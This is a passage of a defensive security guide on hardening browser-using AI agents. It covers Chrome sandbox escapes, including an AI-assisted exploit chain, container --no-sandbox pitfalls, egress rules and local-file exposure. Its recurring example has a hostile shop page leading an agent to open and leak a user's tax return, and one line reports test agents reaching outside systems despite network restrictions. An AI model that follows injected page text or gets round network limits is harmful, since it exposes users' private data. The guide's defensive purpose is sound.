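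Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's security, describes both as logic bugs in the abstract of a conference talk, *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. He expects such bugs to remain even after Chrome's developers have fixed every memory error. After the two fixes, his team did a wider analysis and further hardening. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google also introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for serious sandbox escapes that don't involve memory errors.

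Neither flaw affected Linux, where many agents run, but the next escape may not depend on Windows handles and could affect Linux too.

### The escapes of 2026

One escape that attackers used in 2026 may be more relevant to agents on Linux. CVE-2026-5281 was a flaw in Dawn, the part of Chromium that gives pages access to the graphics card through the WebGPU interface. Dawn kept using memory after releasing it. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) says that an attacker who had already compromised a renderer could exploit this to run more code. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 146 around the start of April.

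Dawn runs mostly in the GPU process. According to Chromium's description of its Linux sandbox, the seccomp-BPF filter serves as both layers for that process and is on by default. An attacker who ran code there would still be restricted by the filter, but not by the separate namespaces and empty directory that confine a renderer. Chromium's documents are inconsistent, however, and the list for version 128 includes the GPU process among those that are unsandboxed on desktop Linux. Developers can check their own browser at `chrome://gpu`.

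XBOW's chain from August is a better guide to the future for developers, because AI models did much of the work. Its last step exploited a wrong assumption in Crashpad, which suspends a crashed process and reads its memory to write a report. Windows has an option that lets a thread keep running during such a suspension. XBOW used that thread to change the memory's permissions while Crashpad was reading it, which led to code running outside the renderer's sandbox. In XBOW's demonstration, a web page opened Calculator on Windows.

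Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first reward of that size for a full chain under rules it introduced in April. Google fixed the flaws in its August and September updates, and IlSoftware.it reports that Chrome 153 and later are safe from them. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, a Romanian news report, adds that XBOW knows of no sign that anyone used the chain against real users.

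### What AI changed in XBOW's attack

XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain, and says XBOW's previous submission took two months. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model calls cost about $40,000.

XBOW ran several narrow searches in parallel instead of asking one agent to attack Chrome from start to finish. The agents read Chromium's source code, tested ideas and wrote early versions of the exploit's parts. People chose the targets, checked the results and decided which bugs to combine. Playtech quotes Dolan-Gavitt as saying that the team used quite a lot of human expertise and judgement, so it would be wrong to conclude that a model could repeat the attack alone.

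Google's payment is good evidence that the exploit worked. It doesn't confirm the comparison with human teams, which comes from a company that sells this kind of testing. XBOW had also learned from its earlier attempt, so practice may explain some of the drop from two months to six days. Even so, a skilled team with $40,000 to spend on model calls found and chained three previously unknown bugs in less than a week.

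This weakens the common argument that sandbox escapes are too expensive to use on ordinary people. The attackers Kaspersky studied sent personalized links that soon stopped working, apparently to keep their escape secret. If attackers can develop a replacement in a week instead of half a year, they have less reason to be so careful. They would still need experts, and most agents are unlikely to encounter a brand-new escape.

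Bugs that Google has already fixed are probably a greater risk for most agents. Chromium is open source, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix to see what was wrong. An attacker who starts from a published fix can skip much of the search that XBOW's agents had to do, and models that are good at reading source code should speed up the rest. XBOW didn't test this, but it follows from the tasks its agents performed. Such an attack targets browsers that don't have the fix, and automation libraries make it easy to end up with an outdated browser.

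### How an agent's browser falls behind

Between January and 9 November 2026, Google patched eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). It also patched eight in 2025. At the 2026 rate of about one every six weeks, a browser that stays on one version for three months would typically miss two such fixes, and many fixes for flaws not known to have been exploited. The November update fixed nine flaws in total.

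An ordinary copy of Chrome usually downloads updates by itself and applies them when it restarts. The browsers that come with automation libraries don't:

- Playwright downloads a browser build chosen for the installed version of Playwright. The build stays the same until the developer upgrades Playwright and runs its install command again.
- Puppeteer by default downloads a matching version of Chrome for Testing, an edition that Google makes for automation and that doesn't update itself.
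- Selenium normally uses a browser that is already on the machine. If it can't find one, it can download Chrome for Testing.

A developer who tests a website wants the same browser every day, so that a failed test points to a change in the website. But an unchanging browser puts a browsing agent at risk because it doesn't get fixes for newly discovered security holes.

Containers add another delay. If an agent runs from a Docker image that includes Playwright and its browser, Google's fix can't reach it until Playwright's maintainers publish a version that includes the patched browser. The agent's developer then has to adopt that version, rebuild the image and replace the running containers. Many projects pin their libraries to specific versions, so they won't take the new Playwright release until someone changes the version number.

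Linux distributions can also fall behind. Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2025-4609* lists Chromium 143 as the security version for the bookworm release and Chromium 120, which came out about two years earlier, for the older bullseye release. Debian marks the older package as vulnerable to CVE-2025-4609, which is misleading because that flaw affects only Windows, but a browser two years out of date lacks fixes for many other flaws. A newly built image can therefore contain an old Chromium if it is based on an old Debian release.

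The flaw in the 1999 XML library shows how little time there may be to install a fix. IBTimes Australia reports that an anonymous researcher told Google about the flaw on 6 November and that Google released the fix on 9 November. Information Age says Hardarson reported it, so the three-day interval is uncertain. By the time Information Age published its article, someone had publicly shared a test that could crash an unpatched Chrome. US federal agencies had until 24 November to install the fix, 15 days after its release.

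For an agent that opens unfamiliar websites, 15 days is too long. Its developer should aim to install the fix for an exploited flaw within a day or two, and other security updates within a week. Rebuilding by hand every time is tedious, so the rebuild should be automatic and include a short test that the agent still works.

Playwright's `channel="chrome"` option starts the machine's ordinary copy of Google Chrome, which gets Google's fixes without waiting for a Playwright release. On Linux, particularly in a container, the developer still has to install the updated package. A new Chrome version can also break something in Playwright, but that is a smaller problem than running a browser with a known security hole. The agent should also close the browser after each task, because a session that runs for weeks keeps using the old version.

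The developer can make the agent program check the browser's version at startup and exit if the browser is too old. The check should use the full version number and build date, because an early build of version 158 could lack a fix that Google later added to version 157. This matters for Playwright, whose bundled build is often one major version ahead of the Chrome that most people use.

Installing every update immediately still leaves some exposure, because attackers were using all eight of the year's exploited flaws before Google released a fix. If the developer can't yet install an available fix, the safest choice is to pause the agent or limit it to a few trusted sites.

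## Chromium run with --no-sandbox inside containers

A browsing agent often loses Chromium's sandbox when its developer moves it from a laptop to a server. On the server, the agent usually runs in a container, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel. Chromium's sandbox often can't start inside a container. The quickest way to get the browser running is to disable the sandbox with `--no-sandbox`, and several agent tools add this flag automatically.

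### Why the sandbox fails to start

Docker runs programs in containers as root unless another user is set in the image or by the developer. Chromium refuses to start as root with its sandbox on. In August 2023 rodyb, a user of Grafana's forum, ran a browser test and got the error "Running as root without --no-sandbox is not supported", and the reply explained how to pass the flag. Running Chromium as a non-root user is the better fix, but the error message mentions only the flag.

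For an ordinary user, the obstacle is Docker's default security profile, which blocks the system calls that create user namespaces. Chromium builds the first layer of its Linux sandbox from these namespaces. The profile is a seccomp filter, like the one Chromium puts on its renderers, but it covers every process in the container. According to Docker, it disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls, including `unshare`, `setns` and the forms of `clone` that create namespaces. In Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 6*, `unshare` fails in a standard Docker container with "Operation not permitted" and succeeds once the filter is off.

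Chromium's older root helper can't create namespaces in a default Docker container either, because that requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, an administrative power that Docker doesn't grant by default, even to root.

The host can also block the user namespaces that Chromium's sandbox uses. Since version 23.10, Ubuntu has restricted them through AppArmor, a Linux feature that sets permissions for individual programs. A program can create a user namespace only if its AppArmor profile has a rule allowing it or it holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

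Chromium's *apparmor userns restrictions* explains that AppArmor's restrictions on user namespaces break the sandbox in developer builds, because AppArmor profiles allow browsers by their location on disk. GitLab's *unprivileged_userns profile interferes with Chromium sandbox* describes the same failure in a modified Chromium on Ubuntu 24.04. Playwright keeps its browsers in a cache directory under the user's home, so they are likely to have the same problem.

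The Chromium project calls turning off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine the easiest fix, but warns that this disables a useful security feature. Writing an AppArmor profile for just the browser takes longer, but leaves the restriction in place for everything else.

The restriction exists because user namespaces let ordinary programs reach kernel code that previously only root could reach. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* notes that attackers have repeatedly used user namespaces to exploit kernel bugs. Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction, according to the same page.

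### Agent tools that turn the sandbox off

Browser Use is a widely used open-source framework for browsing agents. Its `chromium_sandbox` option defaults to true except in Docker, according to *All Parameters*. This is better than Playwright's default when the agent runs on a laptop, but not when it runs in a Docker container on a server.

In a fork of Browser Use, whose source code may differ from the current release, setting the option to true has no effect in Docker. Whenever the program detects Docker, it adds a fixed set of flags that includes `--no-sandbox`, whatever the option's value. The `ignore_default_args` option doesn't help either, because it removes flags from a different list.

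The same set includes `--disable-site-isolation-trials`, which turns off site isolation to reduce memory use by 10–16%, according to a comment in the code. A developer who gets the sandbox working should remove this flag too. Otherwise the kettle shop and the user's webmail could share a renderer, and an exploit on the shop's page could read the mail without leaving the sandbox.

Another tool, agent-browser, lets AI agents control a browser from the command line. Its source code, in Docs.rs' *agent-browser 0.19.0*, adds `--no-sandbox` if the tool is running as root or finds signs of Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or LXC. It skips this step only if the developer has already added the flag. The tool never tests whether the sandbox would start, so even a non-root user in a correctly configured container gets an unsandboxed browser.

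With either tool, the developer can start Chromium separately with its sandbox on and have the tool connect to it. Browser Use takes the browser's address in its `cdp_url` option. The connection uses the debugging port, which needs its own protection.

Docker doesn't grant the privileges Chromium's sandbox needs by default, but developers can change those defaults. Some developers still believe they have to use `--no-sandbox`. A comment in OpenClaw's *fix: sandbox browser docker no-sandbox rollout*, a code change to an open-source AI agent, claims that the sandbox "cannot work inside Docker containers" because of the default privileges. A maintainer of browserless, which packages browsers for Docker, gave a more accurate reason in the GitHub thread *Start browser with sandbox enabled*: the project adds the flag because it doesn't ship a seccomp profile.

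Warp, which runs coding agents in cloud environments, takes the opposite approach. Its *Browser use* advises developers to prefer non-root containers, so that Chromium can run its own sandbox, and to consider limiting internet access to known-safe domains. This is good advice, but developers using Docker's default profile have to change the profile as well as the user for the sandbox to run.

### Whether the container can replace the sandbox

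Chromium's sandbox separates a page's code from the rest of the browser. A container, the usual justification for running with `--no-sandbox`, confines the browser as a whole by separating it from the host. Without the sandbox, an attacker who takes over a renderer can reach whatever else is in the container.

Suppose the hostile kettle shop exploits a bug in V8, and the agent's browser runs as root in a container with `--no-sandbox`. The attacker gains:

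- **The cookies of every site in the profile.** Browser Use and agent-browser both start Chromium with `--password-store=basic`, which stops it from using the desktop's password store to protect them.
- **The agent's code and keys, if they share the container.** Besides reading the API key, root can edit the agent program, so that the agent's next task runs the attacker's version.
- **Later tasks.** If the container keeps running, the attacker can watch what the next user does in it.
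- **The container's network access.** The attacker can connect directly to internal services, without the limits that a browser places on web pages.

Running as an ordinary user stops the attacker from changing files owned by root, but most of this list still applies. Puppeteer Guide notes that a compromised browser worker can still read its secrets, copy the pages it renders and call internal services without root access.

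The container still protects the host's other processes, files the developer hasn't shared with it, and the contents of other containers. But the most valuable data an agent can access is often the user's logins and the API key, and in many set-ups both are inside the container.

Dropping the sandbox also weakens the container's boundary. Docker's system call filter has to work for databases, compilers and nearly everything else people put in containers, and Docker describes it as only "moderately protective". Chromium's filter can be much tighter because it only has to suit a renderer. Without Chromium's filter, the attacker can make many more system calls and has a better chance of finding a kernel bug that lets them escape the container.

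Docker blocks some system calls because of kernel bugs that programs inside a container can exploit. It blocks `io_uring`, a fast way to read and write data, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers. It also blocks a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption code, because of CVE-2026-31431, which lets a program in a container gain privileges.

Relying on the container alone is easiest to justify when it holds little to steal. If a service with no logins, keys or access to internal systems takes one screenshot of a public page and then destroys the container, Chromium's sandbox mostly protects the kernel. Even then, the sandbox is worth keeping because it takes little more than a configuration file.

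### Containers, virtual machines and separate hosts

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. This makes it much harder for an attacker who escapes the browser to reach the host, but it doesn't limit what they can steal from inside the VM.

| Outer isolation | What an attacker needs to reach the developer's machine | What they already have |
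|---|---|---|
| Container on that machine | A flaw in the shared kernel or the container software, or a careless setting | Everything in the container |
| VM on that machine | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a careless setting | Everything in the VM |
| Separate host | A way in over the network, or stolen credentials | Everything in the browser's environment on that host |

Puppeteer Guide suggests two options that fall between the first two rows, gVisor and microVMs. gVisor handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly.

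Freestyle's *How to Run Chromium in a Sandbox* uses "sandbox" to mean a VM, not Chromium's own sandbox. Freestyle rents out VMs, and its guide shows how to run Chromium in one as root with `--no-sandbox`. A malicious site that took over the browser could take any logins in it and would be root in the VM from the start. A kernel bug would give the site control of the VM but not of the developer's laptop.

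The flag also looks unnecessary here. Freestyle's only stated reason for it is that the browser runs as root, but the developer controls the whole VM and could create an ordinary user and name it in the file that starts the browser. The guide's disposable VMs are a better idea. The guide installs Chromium once, saves a snapshot, and creates new VMs from it, so a developer can give each task a fresh one. But its example for computer-use agents keeps one browser running with its tabs, cookies and profile intact, which loses much of the benefit of a fresh VM.

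Running the browser on a separate host keeps it off the developer's machine. Google's *Computer Use* describes a service that runs a browser in a container on Google's systems and lets the agent control it through an API or Playwright. Google doesn't say there whether Chromium's own sandbox is on, so a developer who plans to log in to anything should ask Google.

For a deployed service, OpenAI recommends isolated hosts or VMs, with separate authentication for each session. A container with a working Chromium sandbox is reasonable for one developer's own tasks. A service that opens untrusted pages for many customers should use VMs, because one kernel bug could otherwise expose every customer on the machine.

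### A container in which the sandbox works

Playwright publishes instructions for running Chromium with its sandbox on in Docker. Combined with Puppeteer Guide's advice and OpenAI's, they give this procedure:

1. **Use an ordinary user.** Playwright's image includes one called `pwuser`. In an image without one, the developer can create it with `adduser`.
2. **Allow user namespaces.** Playwright's seccomp profile is a copy of Docker's default that also permits `clone`, `setns` and `unshare`. Puppeteer Guide adds that `user.max_user_namespaces` on the host must not be zero, and that the host's AppArmor policy must not block the calls.
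3. **Give Chromium enough shared memory.** Playwright recommends `--ipc=host`, which lets the container use the host's shared memory. Puppeteer Guide's `--shm-size=2g` is safer because the container gets 2 GB of its own.
4. **Keep the host out of the container.** OpenAI's desktop container gets no personal files, credentials or Docker socket. The socket is the file through which programs give Docker commands, and anyone who can use it can start a new container with the host's whole disk inside.
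5. **Turn on Chromium's sandbox.** In Playwright this means `chromium_sandbox=True`. The developer should also check that the agent tool doesn't add `--no-sandbox` or `--no-zygote`. The latter can stop the sandbox from starting, and the Browser Use fork adds both in Docker.
6. **Throw the container away after each task.** Docker's `--rm` option deletes the container and the files inside it when it stops.

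The resulting command might look like this, with names that the developer chooses for the profile, network and image:

```
docker run --rm --init --shm-size=2g \
  --user pwuser \
  --security-opt seccomp=chromium.json \
  --network browser-only \
  my-browser-image
```

The agent program and its API key belong outside this container.

Step 2 goes against Docker's recommendation to keep the default profile. The change exposes more of the kernel to programs in the container, which is the risk that Ubuntu's restriction addresses. It is still worthwhile for an agent that opens unfamiliar pages. Chromium's filter should stop a compromised renderer from making the newly permitted calls, so an attacker would generally have to escape the sandbox before using them, whereas with `--no-sandbox` there is no sandbox to escape.

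An old copy of the profile can be unsafe, however, because Docker updates its default as people find kernel flaws. A copy made before Docker blocked `io_uring` or the encryption sockets would still allow them. The developer should add the three calls to Docker's current profile, and do so again whenever Docker changes it.

Playwright also suggests `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN` for developers who see strange errors while working locally. The flag gives the container broad administrative privileges that Docker normally withholds. Puppeteer Guide advises against it, and an agent that visits untrusted pages shouldn't run with it.

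Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, needs similar settings. Puppeteer Guide recommends running the browser as an ordinary user with `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` and, where the cluster supports it, `hostUsers: false`, which gives the container's users no special rights on the host. It also recommends leaving out the service account token, a credential for Kubernetes, if the browser doesn't need it. The example image in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* runs Playwright as an ordinary user, but Playwright still leaves Chromium's sandbox off by default.

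### Checking that the sandbox is on

Puppeteer Guide recommends starting Chromium in the container without `--no-sandbox` to see whether it can run, then testing again with the real application, which may add its own flags.

The guide also recommends checking that the renderers show seccomp restrictions. This check can mislead in Docker, because Docker's own seccomp filter applies to every process in the container, so even an unsandboxed renderer shows restrictions. The `chrome://sandbox` page is clearer, though cut-down headless builds may not include it.

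Otherwise, the developer can read `/proc/<pid>/status` inside the container, where `<pid>` is a renderer's process ID. On a recent kernel, the `Seccomp_filters` value should be higher for a renderer than for the browser process. The renderer's `NSpid` line should list at least two process IDs, because a sandboxed renderer has another ID inside its own namespace. The agent's start-up script can run both checks and stop if either fails.

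### Egress rules

An ordinary Docker container can usually reach the whole internet and the office network. Egress rules limit this access from outside the browser, so they apply to both a compromised renderer and a misdirected agent.

Three kinds of address need particular care:

- **Loopback addresses**, such as `127.0.0.1`, lead back to the same machine. In a container with its own network they reach only programs in that container, such as a control page for the agent. A firewall outside never sees this traffic, so the developer should keep other services out of the browser's container.
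- **Internal addresses** mostly begin with `10.`, `192.168.` or `172.16.` to `172.31.`. Staff wikis, databases and router settings pages usually have addresses in these ranges.
- **Cloud metadata services** usually answer at `169.254.169.254`. A server in the cloud uses this address to look up its own settings and often to get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

Blocking the metadata address stops both a misdirected agent and an attacker running code outside Chromium's sandbox from reaching the metadata service. Google's service requires a special header on each request, and Amazon's can require a token. An agent that only types the address into a tab can't supply these, but the attacker can.

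The rules should check the IP address as well as the domain name. An attacker can register an ordinary-looking domain and point it at `192.168.1.1`, so a rule that only blocks suspicious names would let the request through. IPv6 addresses need equivalent rules.

OpenAI's set-up recipes include two examples of isolated networks. In one, a container with a Linux desktop and Firefox can use its own loopback address but can't reach external sites, other containers or the host's network. The agent program sends clicks and takes screenshots through Docker's `exec` command, so it doesn't need a network connection to the desktop.

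The other example lets a person watch the desktop. It puts the desktop on an internal network and connects a separate viewer container to both that network and one the host can reach. The viewer connects only to one fixed address on the desktop, and the person opens it at `127.0.0.1:6080` on the host. The viewer has no password, and OpenAI warns that other users of the same computer can open it too, so this setup suits only a trusted, single-user machine.

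Comparing kettle prices requires internet access, so neither example would work for it. For such tasks, OpenAI recommends a VM or egress rules. A developer can adapt the viewer's layout by putting the browser on an internal network and connecting a proxy, a program that forwards web requests, to both that network and the internet. The proxy forwards requests for the three shops and rejects all others. An attacker who takes over the browser can ignore its proxy setting, but can't reach the internet any other way. Browser Use's `allowed_domains` option, by contrast, restricts navigation from within the agent's own software.

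The proxy should also handle DNS lookups, so that the browser's container needs no access to outside name servers. With that access, an attacker could put stolen data in a domain name and read it when the lookup reaches a server they run.

Shops often load images and scripts from other companies' domains, so a strict allowlist will break some pages at first. The developer can read the proxy's log and add the domains the task needs. Adding a large shared hosting service is risky because an attacker may be able to open an account there and receive data through it.

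Freestyle's VMs start with no network access, a good default, but every sample in its guide then allows all public destinations. That rule probably blocks internal addresses but lets the browser send stolen data to any server on the internet. A developer who copies a sample should replace the rule once the browser is installed.

OpenClaw puts its browser containers on a dedicated Docker network instead of Docker's default shared network. This separates the browser from other containers, but doesn't by itself limit internet access. By contrast, Playwright's instructions include an option, `--add-host=hostmachine:host-gateway`, that helps tests reach servers on the host. An agent's container shouldn't have this option, because services meant only for local use often have no password.

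An allow-list can't exclude the hostile kettle shop, because the agent has to visit it. Egress rules can keep the agent away from the user's webmail, but they can't stop it from typing information it already has into the shop's form. Keeping logins and private data out of the task's browser reduces what the shop can get.

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside systems despite network restrictions. Before giving an agent its task, the developer should therefore test the restrictions by trying to reach a forbidden website, an internal address and the metadata service from inside the container. If any connection succeeds, the developer should fix the rules.

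## The --disable-file-system flag and the agent's real routes to local files

The `--disable-file-system` flag in OpenAI's 2025 sample only turns off an old storage interface for web pages. The browser can still access the disk, so an agent can open the user's documents in a tab, attach them to a form and save new files.

### What the flag turns off

The website peter.sh lists Chromium's launch flags with the developers' comments from the source code. In the July 2026 copy, the comment for `--disable-file-system` is "Disable FileSystem API". An API here is a set of functions that the browser offers to scripts on web pages, so the comment concerns what pages can do, not what the browser process can do with the user's rights.

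The code matches the comment. Chromium's *runtime_features.cc* (2013), a source file that switches web features on and off when the browser starts, contains a table of flags and the features they control. In a copy from November 2025, the row for this flag reads:

```
{wrf::EnableFileSystem, switches::kDisableFileSystem, false}
```

If Chromium finds `--disable-file-system` on its command line, it sets the FileSystem feature to false. The flag has only one row in the table, while `--disable-notifications` has two because Chrome's push messages rely on notifications and must be disabled with them.

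Chromium's interface files list the functions that a page can call and mark the ones that depend on a particular feature. Chromium's *Remove FileSystem runtime flag for blink*, a code change that a contributor proposed in 2015, shows two such functions for ordinary pages:

- `webkitRequestFileSystem` asks the browser for storage of a given type and size. The type is either temporary, which the browser may delete when space runs short, or persistent.
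- `webkitResolveLocalFileSystemURL` finds a file or directory in that storage from its address. Despite the word "local", it doesn't accept the path of an arbitrary file on the disk.

Chromium put the same two functions under the feature for workers (scripts that run in the background), along with versions that make the script wait for the result.

A photo-editing site could use this storage to keep a half-finished picture on the user's computer. According to developer documentation on CodeProject, the storage belongs to a single origin, and a site can't use it to reach folders such as My Documents. Turning off the storage therefore doesn't protect those folders.

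The same part of Chromium's code also gives pages read-only access to files that a user drops on the page or selects in an upload field, according to Chromium's description of the older API. The 2015 proposal also covered an interface file for upload fields, so the flag may remove one way for a page to examine a selected file or folder, but it doesn't remove the upload field.

### The newer file pickers

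Websites can now ask for the user's real files through the newer File System Access API. Chromium's *File System Access API* describes functions that open a dialog in which the user selects files or a whole folder, which the website can then access. An online text editor can use this to open a document from the disk and save changes to it.

The flag almost certainly leaves these pickers on, though a developer worried about local files would want them off. The flag's only row in the 2025 table refers to FileSystem, and Chromium's list of web features from about 2022 has separate entries for FileSystem and FileSystemAccess. Entries can list other features they depend on, but the one for FileSystemAccess lists none. An older version of the list, from when the newer API was still called NativeFileSystem, also had separate entries for the two.

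The flag may not even take away a site's private storage. The newer API includes `getDirectory`, which opens the same storage area as the older functions. GitCode's *File System Access API*, a copy of another Chromium page, explains that one specification covers this private storage and another covers the pickers. A site that has moved to `getDirectory` should therefore still work with the flag on.

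Anyone can test this in their own version of Chromium. Start the browser with the flag, open an `https` page and enter these lines in the developer console:

```javascript
"webkitRequestFileSystem" in window
"showOpenFilePicker" in window
```

The expected answers are `false` and `true`. The older function has gone and the file picker is still there.

### Why the flag still exists

In May 2015 the contributor qiankun (2015) tried to delete the feature's on-off setting and, in a companion change to Chromium, the launch flag. The stated reason was that the feature had been stable since 2013. One reviewer approved the change, but another refused it the next day because WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages, still relied on the setting.

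Chromium's developers generally don't want settings like this to last. Chromium's *Runtime Enabled Features* advises removing a feature's entry once the feature has shipped and nobody is likely to need to disable it. But the flag was still on peter.sh's list eleven years after the proposal. Nothing in this history suggests that Chromium's developers meant the flag to protect a user's documents.

Keeping the flag does little harm, apart from breaking the occasional old website. But a developer who sees it in a launch command may think local files are safe and skip the controls that would protect them.

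### Opening a local file in a tab

A `file://` address opens a file on the machine where the browser runs. For example, `file:///home/anna/tax.pdf` opens a document, and `file:///home/anna/` lists the contents of a directory. `--disable-file-system` doesn't affect these addresses. Chromium's sandbox doesn't either, because the browser process opens the file and passes the contents to a renderer.

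Chromium doesn't let a web page, such as the hostile kettle shop, send the browser to a local file through a link or display one in a frame. By default, a local page can't read other local files either. According to peter.sh, the flag `--allow-file-access-from-files` removes this last restriction for testing, so a browsing agent shouldn't run with it.

These restrictions don't stop an agent from reading a file and copying it. If the shop's text leads the model to open Anna's tax return, the next screenshot shows the document, and the model can type the figures into the shop's form. The company that runs the model also receives the tax return in the screenshot.

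Whether an agent can open a `file://` address depends on its tools. If the program only sends the model's clicks and keystrokes to the page, the model generally can't reach the address bar. The model can open a local file if it controls the whole desktop, or if it has a tool that calls Playwright's `goto` with any address the model chooses. Such a tool should accept only `http` and `https` addresses.

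`file://` addresses can expose more than documents. On Linux, `file:///proc/self/environ` might display the browser's environment variables, which is another reason to start it with `env={}`. On Windows, an address such as `file://server/share` can refer to a folder on another machine, and Windows may try to log in to that machine with the user's credentials. An attacker who runs the machine could record the attempt.

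### Uploads and file pickers

When a person clicks an upload field, the browser process shows a file dialog. The page can read the file the person selects, but it can't select one itself. This protects people fairly well, since few would attach a private key to a form that doesn't need one.

An automation library can skip the file-selection dialog, which is there so that the user chooses which file a page receives. Playwright's `set_input_files` takes a path and attaches the file to the field, which is convenient for testing a website. In a browsing agent, the model often supplies the path instead of the user, and it may have taken that path from a hostile page.

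The file-system flag doesn't disable upload fields. Chromium's sandbox doesn't block the upload either, because the browser process has approved the page's access to that file. The Playwright library accepts any path, so developers have to write their own check. In Python it could look like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ALLOWED = Path("/srv/agent/uploads").resolve()

def upload(field, name):
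    path = (ALLOWED / name).resolve(strict=True)
    if not path.is_relative_to(ALLOWED):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    field.set_input_files(path)
```

The program needs to call `resolve` because a path can lead somewhere other than where it seems to. The path `../../../home/anna/tax.pdf` leads out of the upload directory, and a symbolic link inside that directory can point to a file elsewhere. `resolve` finds the real location before the program compares it with the permitted directory. Checking only that the path begins with `/srv/agent/uploads` would miss both cases, and would also accept files in a neighbouring directory called `/srv/agent/uploads-old`.

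The newer file pickers can expose more than an upload field can, because a site may get access to a whole folder and may also ask to change the files in it. Chromium requires a click before it shows a picker, but a click from an automation library counts, and an agent that controls a desktop can then complete the dialog. Pickers are a smaller concern in a browser with no visible window, because there is no dialog to complete.

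Chrome keeps a blocklist of places that these pickers may not open, including the `.ssh` directory where people usually store private keys. By default, a setting in the source code of Chromium (2022) also applies the blocklist to individual files inside a folder the user has selected. The blocklist doesn't cover ordinary upload fields, so a site that can't get a private key through a picker can still receive it through a form.

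### Downloads

The browser process writes downloads to the disk, and neither the file-system flag nor the sandbox prevents this. A downloaded file does little by itself, but an agent with command-line access might run it if the page describes it as a required update.

Agents can also download a private file from one site and upload it to another. Suppose Anna's agent is signed in to her bank and the kettle shop asks for proof of address. The agent could save a bank statement and attach it to the shop's form. A rule that protects Anna's home directory wouldn't help if the agent is allowed to upload files from the download directory.

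Playwright accepts downloads by default. It keeps them in a temporary directory and deletes them when the browser context closes, unless the program saves them elsewhere. An agent that only compares prices doesn't need downloads, so its developer can create the context with `accept_downloads=False`. If an agent does need downloads, the program should save them in a separate directory, outside any directory the agent may upload from. The program should also choose the filenames itself, because a website can suggest the name of a file that already exists.

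### File commands outside the browser

An automation library can also read and write files without using the browser's file features. Playwright can save a screenshot or a PDF to any path that its own process can write to. Its "save state" command stores authentication and session data in a file, so that a later run doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who obtains that file may be able to use the logins.

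Chromium's launch flags don't affect these commands, because Playwright runs as a separate program. Playwright's file access depends on the account that runs it and on any container it runs in.

A container that holds only the browser can therefore leave the developer's files exposed. If Playwright runs on the laptop and controls a browser elsewhere, it can read a file from the laptop and send the contents to that browser to upload, so the browser doesn't need access to the laptop's disk.

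### Browser policies

Policies are settings that an administrator gives to Chrome or Chromium outside the browser's ordinary preferences. A web page can't change them, and neither can an agent that clicks around in the settings page. On Linux, the administrator puts them in a JSON file, for example in `/etc/opt/chrome/policies/managed` for Google Chrome. For an agent that needs no local files, it could contain:

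```json
{
  "URLBlocklist": ["file://*"],
  "AllowFileSelectionDialogs": false,
  "DownloadRestrictions": 3,
  "DefaultFileSystemReadGuardSetting": 2,
  "DefaultFileSystemWriteGuardSetting": 2
}
```

The first line blocks local addresses, including ones the agent types into the address bar. The second turns off file dialogs, and the third blocks all downloads. The last two stop websites from using the newer API to ask for access to the user's files.

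These policies come much closer to doing what the name `--disable-file-system` suggests. However, they work better when a person or a desktop agent operates the browser than when an automation library drives it. Turning off file dialogs probably won't stop `set_input_files`, which doesn't open one, and a library that takes over download handling may also bypass the download policy.

Different builds also read their policies from different directories. The `chrome://policy` page shows which policies the browser has loaded. The developer should then try each blocked action through the agent's own tools, because a loaded policy may not cover the route the agent uses.

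### Path limits in Playwright's MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Playwright's MCP server offers browser actions as tools, so a model in a code editor, for instance, can open pages and fill in forms. Unlike the Playwright library, the server restricts file access by default.

According to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, the restrictions became the default in version 0.0.55. The server now limits navigation to `http:`, `https:`, `about:` and `data:` addresses, which rules out `file://`. It accepts uploads only from the workspace roots, the directories that the AI application has given the server as its workspace. If the application provides none, the server uses the directory it started in. Developers who have pinned an older version should upgrade.

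In Playwright's *File Upload*, the tool for dropping files onto a page takes absolute paths, such as `/home/user/photos/image1.jpg`. Without a path limit, a model could specify any file that the server's account can read.

How much the default protects depends on the workspace:

- If someone starts the server in `/home/anna` and the application names no roots, the limit allows uploads from Anna's whole home directory, including her private keys.
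- If the workspace is a software project, it may contain a `.env` file with API keys and database passwords. The limit allows the model to upload that too.
- If the server saves a login session inside the workspace, a hostile page could ask the agent to save the session and then attach the file.

The workspace for a browsing agent should therefore be an empty directory to which the developer adds only the files the task needs. The server's `--secrets` option reads secrets from a file, and Playwright also lists an `--output-dir` option for files that the server names and writes itself. The secrets file and the output directory should both be outside the workspace.

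Developers can switch the limits off with `--allow-unrestricted-file-access`. This permits uploads from outside the workspace and, according to Playwright, unrestricted access to `file://` addresses. The environment variable `PLAYWRIGHT_MCP_ALLOW_UNRESTRICTED_FILE_ACCESS` has the same effect, according to Playwright. Someone who reviews only the launch command could miss it, so developers should also check the server's environment and configuration file.

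The `browser_run_code_unsafe` tool lets the model bypass the limits without changing any of these settings. It runs JavaScript inside the Playwright server's process, so a script could read a file directly instead of going through the upload tool. Playwright calls the tool "RCE-equivalent", meaning that access to it is as powerful as the ability to run code on the machine remotely.

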